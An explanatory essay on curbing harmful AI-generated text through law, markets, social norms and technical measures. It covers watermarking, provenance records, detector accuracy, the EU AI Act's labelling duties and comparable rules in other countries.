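# Law, market pressure and social norms as ways to limit harmful AI-generated text

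## The problem and the four kinds of constraint

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train it on a body of writing that often runs to hundreds of billions of words, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by LLMs. LLMs reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026, around half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 24% used them daily, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay.

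Generated text means text that an LLM wrote or substantially rewrote. It costs almost nothing to make, and most of it is harmless, such as a hairdresser's web page, a translated menu, a cover letter, or an email tidied by a chatbot for someone writing in a second language. But some of it does damage. Content farms, which publish in bulk to earn advertising money with little or no editing, fill search results with it. Sellers use it to post fake reviews, lawyers file briefs with it that cite nonexistent cases, and governments use it for propaganda. People have tried to limit the damage by passing laws, cutting off the money, showing disapproval, and changing the software that distributes text. How well each method works depends on the harm and on what the person posting the text stands to gain.

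### What the harm consists of

*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies, narrowed from almost 2,000 records, and arranges the harms of LLMs by stage, from the energy used in training to the use of models in high-stakes decisions. Its separation of faulty output, deliberate misuse and effects on society as a whole is more relevant to where text ends up than much of the rest, because it sorts cases by who is to blame. Misuse has a culprit, while faulty output may have only a careless user behind it, and an effect on society may have thousands of contributors who each did very little.

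The harms from the spread of AI-generated text are deception, falsehoods about real people, and a volume of text that buries better work. Jones and Bergen define deception as manipulating people by inducing false beliefs in them. Their definition doesn't require intention, so it includes the false statements that models produce by accident, often called hallucinations, as well as lies that somebody requested. They admit that people do not normally call an honest mistake deception. The wide definition is still the useful one here, because a shopper who trusts a fake review and a judge who trusts an invented citation both end up believing something false, even though the seller intended this and the lawyer probably did not. Intention does affect the remedy, since the threat of punishment may deter a liar but a careless person needs a reason to check the text.

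A false statement about a real person, such as a claim that a named councillor took bribes, also deceives its readers, but it harms the councillor most. This concentration of harm matters for the law because the victim knows about the injury, can often prove it, and has a motive to sue.

A large volume of text can do harm even if every piece in it is accurate. Suppose that 200 articles exist on some subject, that 100 of them are worth reading, and that a reader opens them at random and spends half a minute judging each one. The reader needs about two tries, or one minute, to find a good article. Add 800 worthless articles and the same search takes about ten tries, or five minutes. The first of those 800 lengthens the search by only about a hundredth of a try, or 0.3 seconds. But if 10,000 people search, that one article wastes 50 minutes of their time in total, and its publisher bears none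 of that loss.

Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Search engines and other platforms (services that carry or rank other people's content) reduce the harm by sorting good content from bad, but they then have to pay for the sorting. Cisternas and Vásquez, in a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, model a similar externality on social media, where each user's behaviour affects the average quality of the news that others see. Their model also suggests that the number of bad items is a poor measure of harm. Because users' efforts to check stories reinforce one another, users can be better off in a situation with more fake news than in one with less.

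One bad text and a flood of mediocre ones therefore call for different treatment. Someone can lose a job because a single employer read a defamatory article, and taking the article down early prevents most of the avoidable harm. Taking down one of the 800 filler articles barely helps the reader, who benefits only if fewer people find it worthwhile to post them.

### How much generated text there is

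The most thorough measurement of generated text on the open web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web scans, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They used software to score each page for signs of machine authorship, then a statistical model to correct the totals for the software's mistakes. To establish how often the software flags human writing, they used pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published generated text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an LLM had generated or edited.

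The share has grown faster over time, rising by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them, and found that 78.8% of the rise since the end of 2021 came from the two least-linked tiers. These consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Much of this reflects the tiers' size, since they hold 70.5% of all pages. But generated or edited text also appears on a larger share of pages in the least-linked tier (27.5%) than in the most-linked (11.6%).

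Pew's estimate is much lower. Bestvater and colleagues found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English-language pages they sampled in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. Part of the gap presumably comes from method. According to the methodology published with its essay, Pew Research Center counted the pages flagged by one detector, software that estimates from the text itself whether a model wrote it, and did not correct for pages the detector missed. Old pages also lower the average. Pew's figure is 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and they are not a random selection. The threefold gap leaves the level uncertain, but both teams find steep growth, which is the firmer result.

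Neither team measured harm. The 24% estimate from Visokay and colleagues includes much harmless text and misses some harmful text. It counts edited text together with generated text, so a page that its author asked a chatbot to polish counts the same as one that no human ever read. It also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and everything behind a login, which excludes individual reviews and most of social media, where deception can be profitable.

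Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, against about 6% on the addresses of American universities and government bodies. The difference may partly reflect a financial motive, since a commercial site that publishes more pages has more chances to attract a customer or show an advertisement. Universities and government bodies could also be more cautious about using such text.

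### Lessig's four constraints

Money is one of several things that affect whether people post. Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, proposed a scheme for considering them together that became a standard starting point in internet law. *The New Chicago School* (Lessig, 1998) aimed to combine economic accounts of regulation with accounts based on social norms, and the book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) brought the idea to a wider readership. In Lessig's scheme, four things constrain what a person does: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, meaning the physical or technical make-up of the person's surroundings. On the internet, architecture is the software and hardware, or more plainly, the technical design.

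The revised edition, *Code: Version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006), uses smoking as an example. The law forbids selling cigarettes to minors and smoking on aeroplanes. Norms require passengers to ask before smoking in a private car, but people need not ask at a picnic. Price limits how many cigarettes a smoker can afford. The cigarette's design also matters, since nicotine makes it hard to stop and a strong smell limits where people can smoke. The constraint on the smoker is the sum of all four, and a change in one may support or undermine another.

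*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes how a government can reduce smoking directly, by banning it, or indirectly, through the market by taxing cigarettes, through norms by paying for an advertising campaign, or through design by ordering manufacturers to reduce the nicotine. Legislators have the same choice with generated text. They can fine the person who posts a fake review, or they can require the provider, the company that develops a model and offers it to others, to build a machine-readable mark of AI origin into everything the model produces.

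A footnote in the same article distinguishes the constraints by when they take effect. Law punishes people after they act, and so do norms, unless people have absorbed them and hold themselves back. Prices and technical design constrain people as they act. A locked door, for example, stops a burglar whether or not anyone is watching. The distinction matters a good deal for AI-generated text because punishment requires someone to notice the offence and find the offender, which is hard when the text is cheap to produce, its publisher is anonymous and readers cannot easily tell it from human work.

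Effectiveness is only one test of a constraint. Lessig imagines stopping car radio theft either with life imprisonment for thieves or with an electronic code that makes a radio useless outside its own car. Both might work, but the first would be barbaric. Lessig also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that stigma can threaten liberty as much as the state can. This matters here because disapproval of AI-written text can fall on honest users as well as spammers.

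Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, objects that Lessig's emphasis on market choices presents social problems as separate individual decisions, and so focuses on outcomes and neglects the process behind them. This is a fair objection to any account that starts from what one person stands to gain or lose. Such an account still explains well why content farms multiplied when LLMs arrived, but it doesn't fully describe how people publish.

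### When posting a piece pays

Putting a price on each constraint makes the four easier to compare. Posting a piece of text pays when

**v·r > c + q·L + s**

This inequality is the publishing condition. On the left, v is the number of readers and r is the revenue per reader, usually from advertising. On the right, c is the cost of producing the piece, q is the chance that someone catches and penalises the publisher, and L is the size of the penalty. The product q·L is therefore the expected penalty, which is the publisher's average loss per piece over many pieces. The last term, s, is the social cost, which includes lost reputation, hostile comments and the publisher's own discomfort, expressed in money.

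Kshetri and Voas (2017) published an earlier version of this cost-benefit comparison in *The Economics of "Fake News"*, when, as far as they knew, people still wrote fake news by hand. In their model, a fraudster goes ahead if the monetary and psychological benefits exceed the sum of the investment, the income forgone from other work, the psychological cost and the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the cost of a conviction multiplied by the probabilities of arrest and of conviction. If the police arrest one offender in ten and courts convict one in ten of those arrested, the combined probability, q, is 1%.

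Their cases came from Macedonia and Georgia, where young people ran American political news sites during the 2016 election. One Macedonian teenager made around $16,000 from two websites between August and November, in a country where the average monthly salary was $371. Production took little effort because the site owners copied their stories. Georgian creators told the *New York Times* that income was their main motive, and Kshetri and Voas infer that they did not feel guilty. They had broken no Georgian law. Almost every term on the right-hand side was therefore close to zero years before LLMs could write a passable article. LLMs have since made it easier to produce text that is not copied.

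A hypothetical article that attracts 40 readers, each worth half a cent in advertising, brings in $0.20. If a person writes it for $20, it loses $19.80 and would need 4,000 readers to break even, so nobody would commission it for the money. If a model writes it for two cents, it makes a profit of $0.18 and breaks even at the fourth reader. Ten thousand such articles would make $1,800. At these rates, the fall in cost has made it profitable to write about the many subjects that would attract between four and 4,000 readers.

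With a penalty of L per article and a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.01 × L, which outweighs a profit of $0.18 only if L exceeds $18. To collect these fines, a regulator would have to bring 100 separate cases against the owner of those 10,000 articles, who may live abroad under another name, and each case would cost far more than $18. If the chance of detection falls to 0.1%, the necessary penalty rises to $180.

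Publishing many articles protects the publisher if the penalty applies to each article, but exposes it if one article can trigger a penalty on the whole site. If each article has an independent 1% risk of being caught, a regulator is practically certain to catch at least one out of 10,000. A rule that let the regulator penalise the whole site after one finding would then need a penalty only slightly above $1,800 to deter the publisher.

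The other constraints act on other terms, and the same two-cent article shows roughly how much each would have to change its term to work on its own.

| Lever | Term | What would make the article unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Law: fines and damages | q·L | A penalty above $18 at a 1% chance of detection, or above $1.80 at 10% |
| Market pressure: advertisers and payment schemes | r | A fall from half a cent per reader to less than a twentieth of a cent |
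| Technical design: ranking and filtering | v | Fewer than four readers |
| Fees for posting, by law or by a platform's own rules | c | An extra charge of more than 18 cents |
| Social norms | s | Disapproval that the publisher would pay more than 18 cents a piece to avoid |

Visible labels, machine-readable marks and detectors have no row of their own because they do not stop harmful text by themselves. They make generated text easier to recognise, which can raise q, help a platform reduce v, or expose the publisher to s.

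The levers also differ in how they affect other writers and publishers. A charge of 18 cents would add less than 1% to the cost of a $20 article, so a professional writer would barely notice it, though people who post without pay might. A general fall in advertising revenue would hurt newspapers as well as content farms, so cutting r helps only if advertisers can tell the two apart. Social cost depends on the publisher having a reputation to lose, so it affects a scholar or a novelist but hardly affects the owner of an anonymous site.

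The inequality leaves out the harm to readers. The 50 minutes that one filler article wastes are an externality, so the publisher has no reason to weigh them against the 18 cents. A lever corrects this to the extent that it makes the publisher bear some of the harm, ideally in proportion to how much the publisher causes. The inequality also doesn't fit the careless lawyer with the invented citation very well, because that lawyer saves some time but earns nothing from readers, and is probably not weighing up a penalty at all.

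For propagandists, v·r has a different meaning. A government that pays for articles to sway a foreign election does not seek advertising revenue, so r is the value it places on reaching one reader, and v·r is the value of the influence it hopes to have. The psychological benefit in Kshetri and Voas's formula could cover something similar in individuals; one Georgian who ran false stories for Trump supporters said he preferred Trump himself. If a sponsor values each reader at five cents, the article with 40 readers is worth $2.00 to it, and advertisers can do nothing about that. At a 1% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $198 per article to deter the sponsor. Against a foreign state, q may be close to zero in any case. That leaves v, the number of people the text reaches, as the term most open to influence, together with s where exposure would discredit the source with readers.

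Lower production costs help propagandists too, though how much is in dispute. Jones and Bergen report earlier researchers' conjecture that cheap text will enlarge existing influence campaigns and draw in new actors, including firms that sell propaganda as a service. They also present the opposite view, that LLMs may add little to the persuasion techniques that advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined. This could happen if LLM output persuades no better than the best human messages, or if opposing campaigns cancel out. The publishing condition cannot settle the question, because r here is what a sponsor believes a reader is worth, and sponsors may well overestimate how many minds their articles change.

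## Telling machine-written text from human text

Many legal, market and social limits on AI-generated text work only if someone can tell whether a machine wrote it. A law that requires labels on generated text has little force against people who leave the label off, unless a regulator can recognise such text. Platforms that refuse to pay for generated articles, journals that ban them and readers who look down on them also need a way to recognise them.

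Some rules on accuracy, fraud and volume work without anyone having to determine whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A court can penalise a lawyer for citing a case that does not exist, a shop can remove a review because the reviewer never bought the product, and a platform can limit every account to ten posts a day. But these rules cannot catch everything, since worthless filler articles may be accurate and lawful, and their publisher may spread thousands of them over many accounts.

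Where origin does matter, a provider can establish it by hiding a signal in the wording or attaching a signed record to a file. Otherwise, someone else has to infer it from the text itself.

### Signals in the wording

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at most steps several tokens would do equally well. A statistical watermark uses this freedom to leave a pattern. In an influential version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list before the model picks each token. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens to detect it.

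Let T be the number of tokens in a passage, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g the number of green tokens in the passage. Someone who has never seen the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance. The detection software calculates how far the actual count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

**z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))**

If the green list covers half the vocabulary, a 200-token human passage would be expected to contain 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A passage with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than two human passages in 100,000 would score that high. A 40-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens (26 of 40) has a z-score of only 1.9, which a few human passages in every hundred would match. A two-line review can therefore be too short to test reliably for a watermark that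 would be clear in an essay.

The green list tilts the model's choice of words a little. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, belongs to a family of methods designed to avoid this. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number decides between them, but with the watermark, the secret key and the few preceding words decide. Each word still appears about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the whole sequence of choices fits it. When Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, it found no statistically significant difference between the ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

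Text watermarks were rare in commercial products until 2026. OpenAI had built one by 2024 but held it back, partly because it might be unfair to non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing (The Decoder, 2024). Search Engine Journal links the decision to a survey of ChatGPT users. A provider presumably risks losing customers if it marks its text and its rivals do not. A new European Union requirement to mark output has reduced that risk because it applies to all providers.

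Google has built its SynthID watermark into Gemini and released the text version as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic applies a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models that carry the watermark, though some older ones do so less reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI announced textGrain, a watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Developers elsewhere can switch it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

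Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. In psychology text, it detected the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words. Anthropic likewise says its own watermark is weak in factual passages and computer code because the watermarking key can't affect the choice of word when only one is correct.

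Paraphrasing weakens any signal in the wording, though a long text may keep enough of it to detect. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that software could still detect a watermark after people had thoroughly reworded the text, but it needed 800 tokens on average. A more basic problem is that anyone can download some models and run them on their own computer. These models need not add a watermark, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

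A detected watermark can also mislead. Anthropic says it shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. If a scholar writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the paper carries a full watermark. If the scholar instead writes in English and has Claude correct the commas, there may be too few changes for the watermark to be detected. People writing a rule against generated text would probably want to allow both uses, but a watermark check would flag the translated paper and might miss the corrected one.

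Few people can look for these marks. Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's software cannot recognise text from ChatGPT, and an editor would have to check with every provider. OpenAI offers its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A magazine editor can therefore ask Anthropic for access, but an ordinary employer or reader does not meet either company's criteria. OpenAI cites the risk of errors as a reason for caution.

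### Records attached to files

Provenance data records where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or image generator adds a cryptographically signed note to the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its contents. Anyone with suitable software can confirm who signed the note. This is stronger evidence than a statistical pattern, which gives only a probability, because nobody can forge the signature without the signer's secret key.

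Because the note is separate from the content, it can disappear when someone uploads a file, changes its format or takes a screenshot, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI therefore also puts a SynthID watermark into the pixels of its images, so that one signal may survive if the other is lost. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found no dedicated public tool for detecting such marks at seven of the 13 companies it examined, most of which generate images, video or sound.

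Text loses its provenance data more easily than a picture does. People usually share a photograph as a file, but they copy and paste text, which leaves the data behind. A signed provenance record could still help with finished documents that stay intact, such as a PDF of a government report. However, a signature can't establish the origin of an essay as it can for a photograph, because a camera can sign a picture at the moment of exposure, while a word processor can record only that somebody typed or pasted the text.

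### Detectors

Detectors work without help from the language model's provider. Some measure how predictable the wording is, since language models tend to produce likely words. Others are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and machine-written examples. Both kinds give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold means that fewer human writers are wrongly flagged but more generated text is missed.

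Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false positives (human text wrongly flagged as generated) it can tolerate, then choose the detection threshold to match. They tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. Pangram, a commercial product, made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer, and it still caught generated text when they capped false positives at 0.5%. The other detectors caught much less under that cap. An open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model wrongly flagged between 30% and 78% of human text, depending on the test.

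A newer comparison by Epoch AI, a research organisation, used detector versions from June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. No detector missed more than two of the 297 passages that LLMs wrote from a simple prompt. But when the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of passages overall, and around a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

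After zero errors in 495 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as three in 495, or 0.6%, by a common rule of thumb. Well-known authors may also be easier to classify than students or people writing in a second language, whose work early detectors often mislabeled as machine-written. Two other checks suggest that Pangram in particular rarely mislabels human text. Visokay and colleagues ran its commercial version on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher reports that it rated all 278 sampled student responses from before ChatGPT as human.

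A detector's published error rate may not hold on real web pages. For the main analysis in the same web study, Visokay and colleagues used an open version of Pangram with its English threshold set to give 1% false positives on a standard collection of human writing. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Detectors also miss more machine-written text in languages other than English. On a collection of such text, the commercial version of Pangram caught 71% and the open version 36%.

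Detectors disagree in a different way about text that a person and a model wrote together. Of 258 such texts, the open version of Pangram flagged 94%, while Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, flagged 34%. Pangram's developers trained it to recognise partial use of AI. Neither figure is simply right, because whoever writes the rule has to decide whether partial use matters.

### What a flag is worth

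Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many writers for each one it correctly flags if generated text is rare among the texts it examines. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions, and its detector catches 90% of the generated ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. If 24% of submissions are generated, the estimated share on the web, the detector catches 216 of those 240 and wrongly flags about eight of the other 760, so about 97% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are generated, it catches 18 of those 20 but wrongly flags about ten of the 980 human submissions, so only about 65% of its flags are correct.

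The next table repeats the calculation with the false-positive rates that Visokay and colleagues measured on old web pages, keeping sensitivity at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags if 24% of texts are generated | Correct flags if 2% are generated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (commercial Pangram) | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 1% (the magazine's detector) | 97% | 65% |
| 4.5% (open Pangram, English pages) | 86% | 29% |
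| 28.5% (open Pangram, bilingual pages) | 50% | 6% |

A detector's false-positive rate matters more when the offence is rarer. With the same detector, a larger share of flags will fall on innocent people at a journal whose authors seldom use LLMs than on a content platform full of spam. Better sensitivity would barely help a magazine where 65% of flags are correct, since raising it from 90% to 100% would increase that share only to 67%.

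How much error is acceptable in a detector depends on how its verdicts are used. If a search engine wrongly moves a flagged page down its results, the owner loses some readers, and the engine can reverse the change. A student wrongly expelled from a university may lose a career. A flag that is right 65% of the time could reasonably decide which submissions an editor reads first, but it is a poor basis for a ban. Lowering a page's rank can still do harm, because a small business may depend on search traffic. Averaging a detector's verdicts over all of a site's pages may not cancel out its mistakes, because false positives cluster by site and the detector could make the same mistake on many pages.

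Word frequencies can help estimate how many texts in a large collection were written with LLMs, but they can't reliably identify which ones. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, tracked words that LLMs favour across millions of research papers. The share of papers containing "additionally" grew by no more than 9% in any year up to 2022, then by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Colour words such as "red" and "blue", used as a control, showed no comparable jump. Gray estimates from several groups of LLM-favoured words that LLMs helped to write more than 10% of papers published in 2024. But about 2.6 million papers that year contained "additionally", "crucial" or "valuable", only about 670,000 more than the earlier trend would suggest. On those figures, an editor who treated the words as proof of LLM use would be wrong about three times in four.

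An investigator needs more than a detector's score to justify punishment. One option is to add a second detector that works differently. The two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used agreed in flagging only 0.3% of 1.77 million old pages in English, some of them bilingual, which is close to what chance would produce if their false positives were unrelated. Requiring both to agree would therefore clear most human-written pages but miss more generated ones. Drafts, a document's editing history or a conversation with the writer can also provide evidence. So can chatbot phrases left in the text, such as "As an AI language model", although Gray notes that early searches found only a few dozen published papers with such traces.

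After testing Pangram in June 2026, Indicator similarly concluded that a detector's verdict should be one part of a wider investigation. But an accusation can do damage before any investigation ends. In October 2026, days after giving the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it that month.

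## Labelling laws and how far they are obeyed

Labelling laws place the duty to identify AI-generated content on the company that built the model and the person who used it. They already know where the content came from, whereas detectors can only estimate it. Some laws require a label that readers can see, and others require a machine-readable mark such as a watermark. The European Union requires both, and its rules cover text, which several other laws leave out.

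### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers and for deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but regulators will probably start from them.

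Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. The duty applies to open-source systems, and to companies outside the EU if people use the output inside it. It doesn't cover computer code, single words, captions, or messages between machines that no human sees. It also exempts light editing, such as correcting grammar, polishing a sentence or translating a text, but it does cover summaries, and paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

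A watermark can't distinguish text that the guidelines require to be watermarked from text that they don't. A translation by Claude, for example, carries a full watermark although the guidelines do not require one. A regulator or editor who finds a watermark therefore still has to ask what the model was used for.

Providers must also make their marks detectable. The European Commission expects them to give people who may come across the content a way to detect the marks, which is hard to reconcile with the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on access to their text detectors. The companies could answer that the Act requires only what is technically feasible, and that an open detector would let people reword a text until the watermark disappeared. No court has yet had to choose between these readings. Editors currently have to consult each provider separately, but this may become easier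 because providers have until 2 February 2027 to make the detection of their watermarks interoperable, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

Deployers must visibly label two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, recordings or videos that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The second is AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people might debate. Its examples include a machine-written summary of a newspaper article about a town council and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, most product descriptions,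 or a chatbot's answer to the one person who asked.

Text is exempt from the labelling duty if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must address the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the text does not count. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

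There is a good case for this exemption, because newspaper readers mostly want to know whether somebody competent has checked an article and will answer for it, and a label on a checked article would tell them little about either. But outsiders can't see whether an article was reviewed. A content farm could name an editor who approves 300 articles a day and claim the exemption, and a regulator would need the farm's internal records to prove that the articles weren't properly reviewed. The requirement for public contact details helps somewhat, because an anonymous site will struggle to claim that anyone holds editorial responsibility.

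The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Under the guidelines, this includes even individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional, so the exemption covers an unpaid enthusiast who writes propaganda for a favourite party but not the owner of a content farm.

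The duty to label text misses much of the harm that generated text does. A site that posts unreviewed articles about vaccines must label them, but a seller who posts fake reviews of a toaster probably need not, unless the reviews make claims about safety. The duty probably does not cover a lawyer's brief either, because it goes to a court and not to the public. A label also does little for a councillor whom an article falsely accuses of taking bribes, because the accusation is still false. According to the guidelines, a label does not affect whether content is illegal.

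### The code of practice, the fines and the first months

Article 50 sets out what providers and deployers must achieve but gives few technical details. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June, adds some. It has one section on marking by providers and another on labelling by deployers. According to *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally expects several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is enough.

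Both layers work less well for text. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a draft of the code allowed providers to use fingerprinting or logging where the other methods were unreliable. With logging, the provider keeps a record of what its model produced and later checks a disputed text against it.

Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, judged it adequate in July, so a company that follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures work, and can expect more questions from regulators. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and a later list from the European Commission (2026) has 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers'. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft,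 Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min. These organisations have reputations to protect and were never the most likely to publish large numbers of unlabelled articles.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower. This lower limit is meant to spare start-ups, but it also protects small content farms. The farm in the first section makes a profit of $1,800 on 10,000 articles. If that is its whole year's business, its turnover is $2,000, and the most a regulator could fine it for an infringement is 3% of that, or $60. L in the publishing condition is then so small that the farm would still make money if regulators caught it every time, unless they fined it repeatedly or used other powers against it.

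A fine of three per cent of turnover would cost a large company such as Google or Microsoft billions of dollars, and both have staff and offices within reach of European regulators. The law therefore puts the most pressure on providers, who are few, rich and easy to find. That may be the right focus if marks survive long enough to be useful, because one provider's decision affects the output of millions of users.

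No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 in its first four months. This is weak evidence of how regulators will behave, partly because some of the duties are so new. An amendment to the Act gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. The grace period didn't cover labels, so deployers have had to label deepfakes made and public-interest texts published since 2 August. An article that a model wrote in July needs a label if it was published in September, but not if it was published in July.

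National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce most of the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Anyone can file a complaint. Before the rules took effect, experts quoted in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes* (2026) warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

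### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Most people see AI-generated content on platforms, but a platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer under the AI Act. Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve marks and labels, though the Commission encourages them to. Platforms' duties come instead from the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022.

The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Article 35 lists measures they might take. One is to prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic, and to give users an easy way to point out such content. That item does not mention text. A platform could still label generated articles to counter disinformation,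 and the marks that Article 50 requires might help it find them, but nothing in the DSA specifically calls for labelling such articles.

Even for images and video, the labelling measure is optional. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes how later guidance brought it closer to an expectation. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend clear labels on deepfakes that stay in place when users reshare the content. But the DSA does not specify what a label should look like or how a platform should correct a mistaken one. Legal scholars cited in the paper also doubt that a missing AI Act label would oblige a platform to take the content down.

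Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the 153 million decisions that platforms had tagged as concerning synthetic media by late April 2026. About 130 million reported removals and 19 million reported demotions, while only 1.4 million, or less than 1%, reported labels. Facebook and Instagram supplied nearly 98% of the total, so the figures mostly reflect one company, Meta. They also reflect how platforms report their decisions more than how they treat synthetic media. A platform can apply the synthetic media tag to a post it removed for fraud or nudity, and Sekwenz points out that the low count for labels does not show how often platforms add labels without reporting them.

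### Rules in other countries

China, California, India and South Korea have all adopted labelling rules, and they disagree about both text and platforms.

| Law | Who must act | Is text covered? | Label or mark | Start and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: labelling measures of 2025 | Providers, platforms and people who post | Yes | Both | 1 September 2025; penalties under existing laws |
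| California: SB 942, amended by AB 853 | Providers with over a million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | No | A mark, plus a label that users can choose to add | 2 August 2026; $5,000 per violation per day |
| India: IT Rules, amended in February 2026 | Platforms and services that help people create content | No, only audio and visual content | Both | 20 February 2026; possible loss of immunity for users' posts |
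| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI products or services | Yes | A label, or a mark with a notice to the user; deepfakes need a clear label | 22 January 2026; up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

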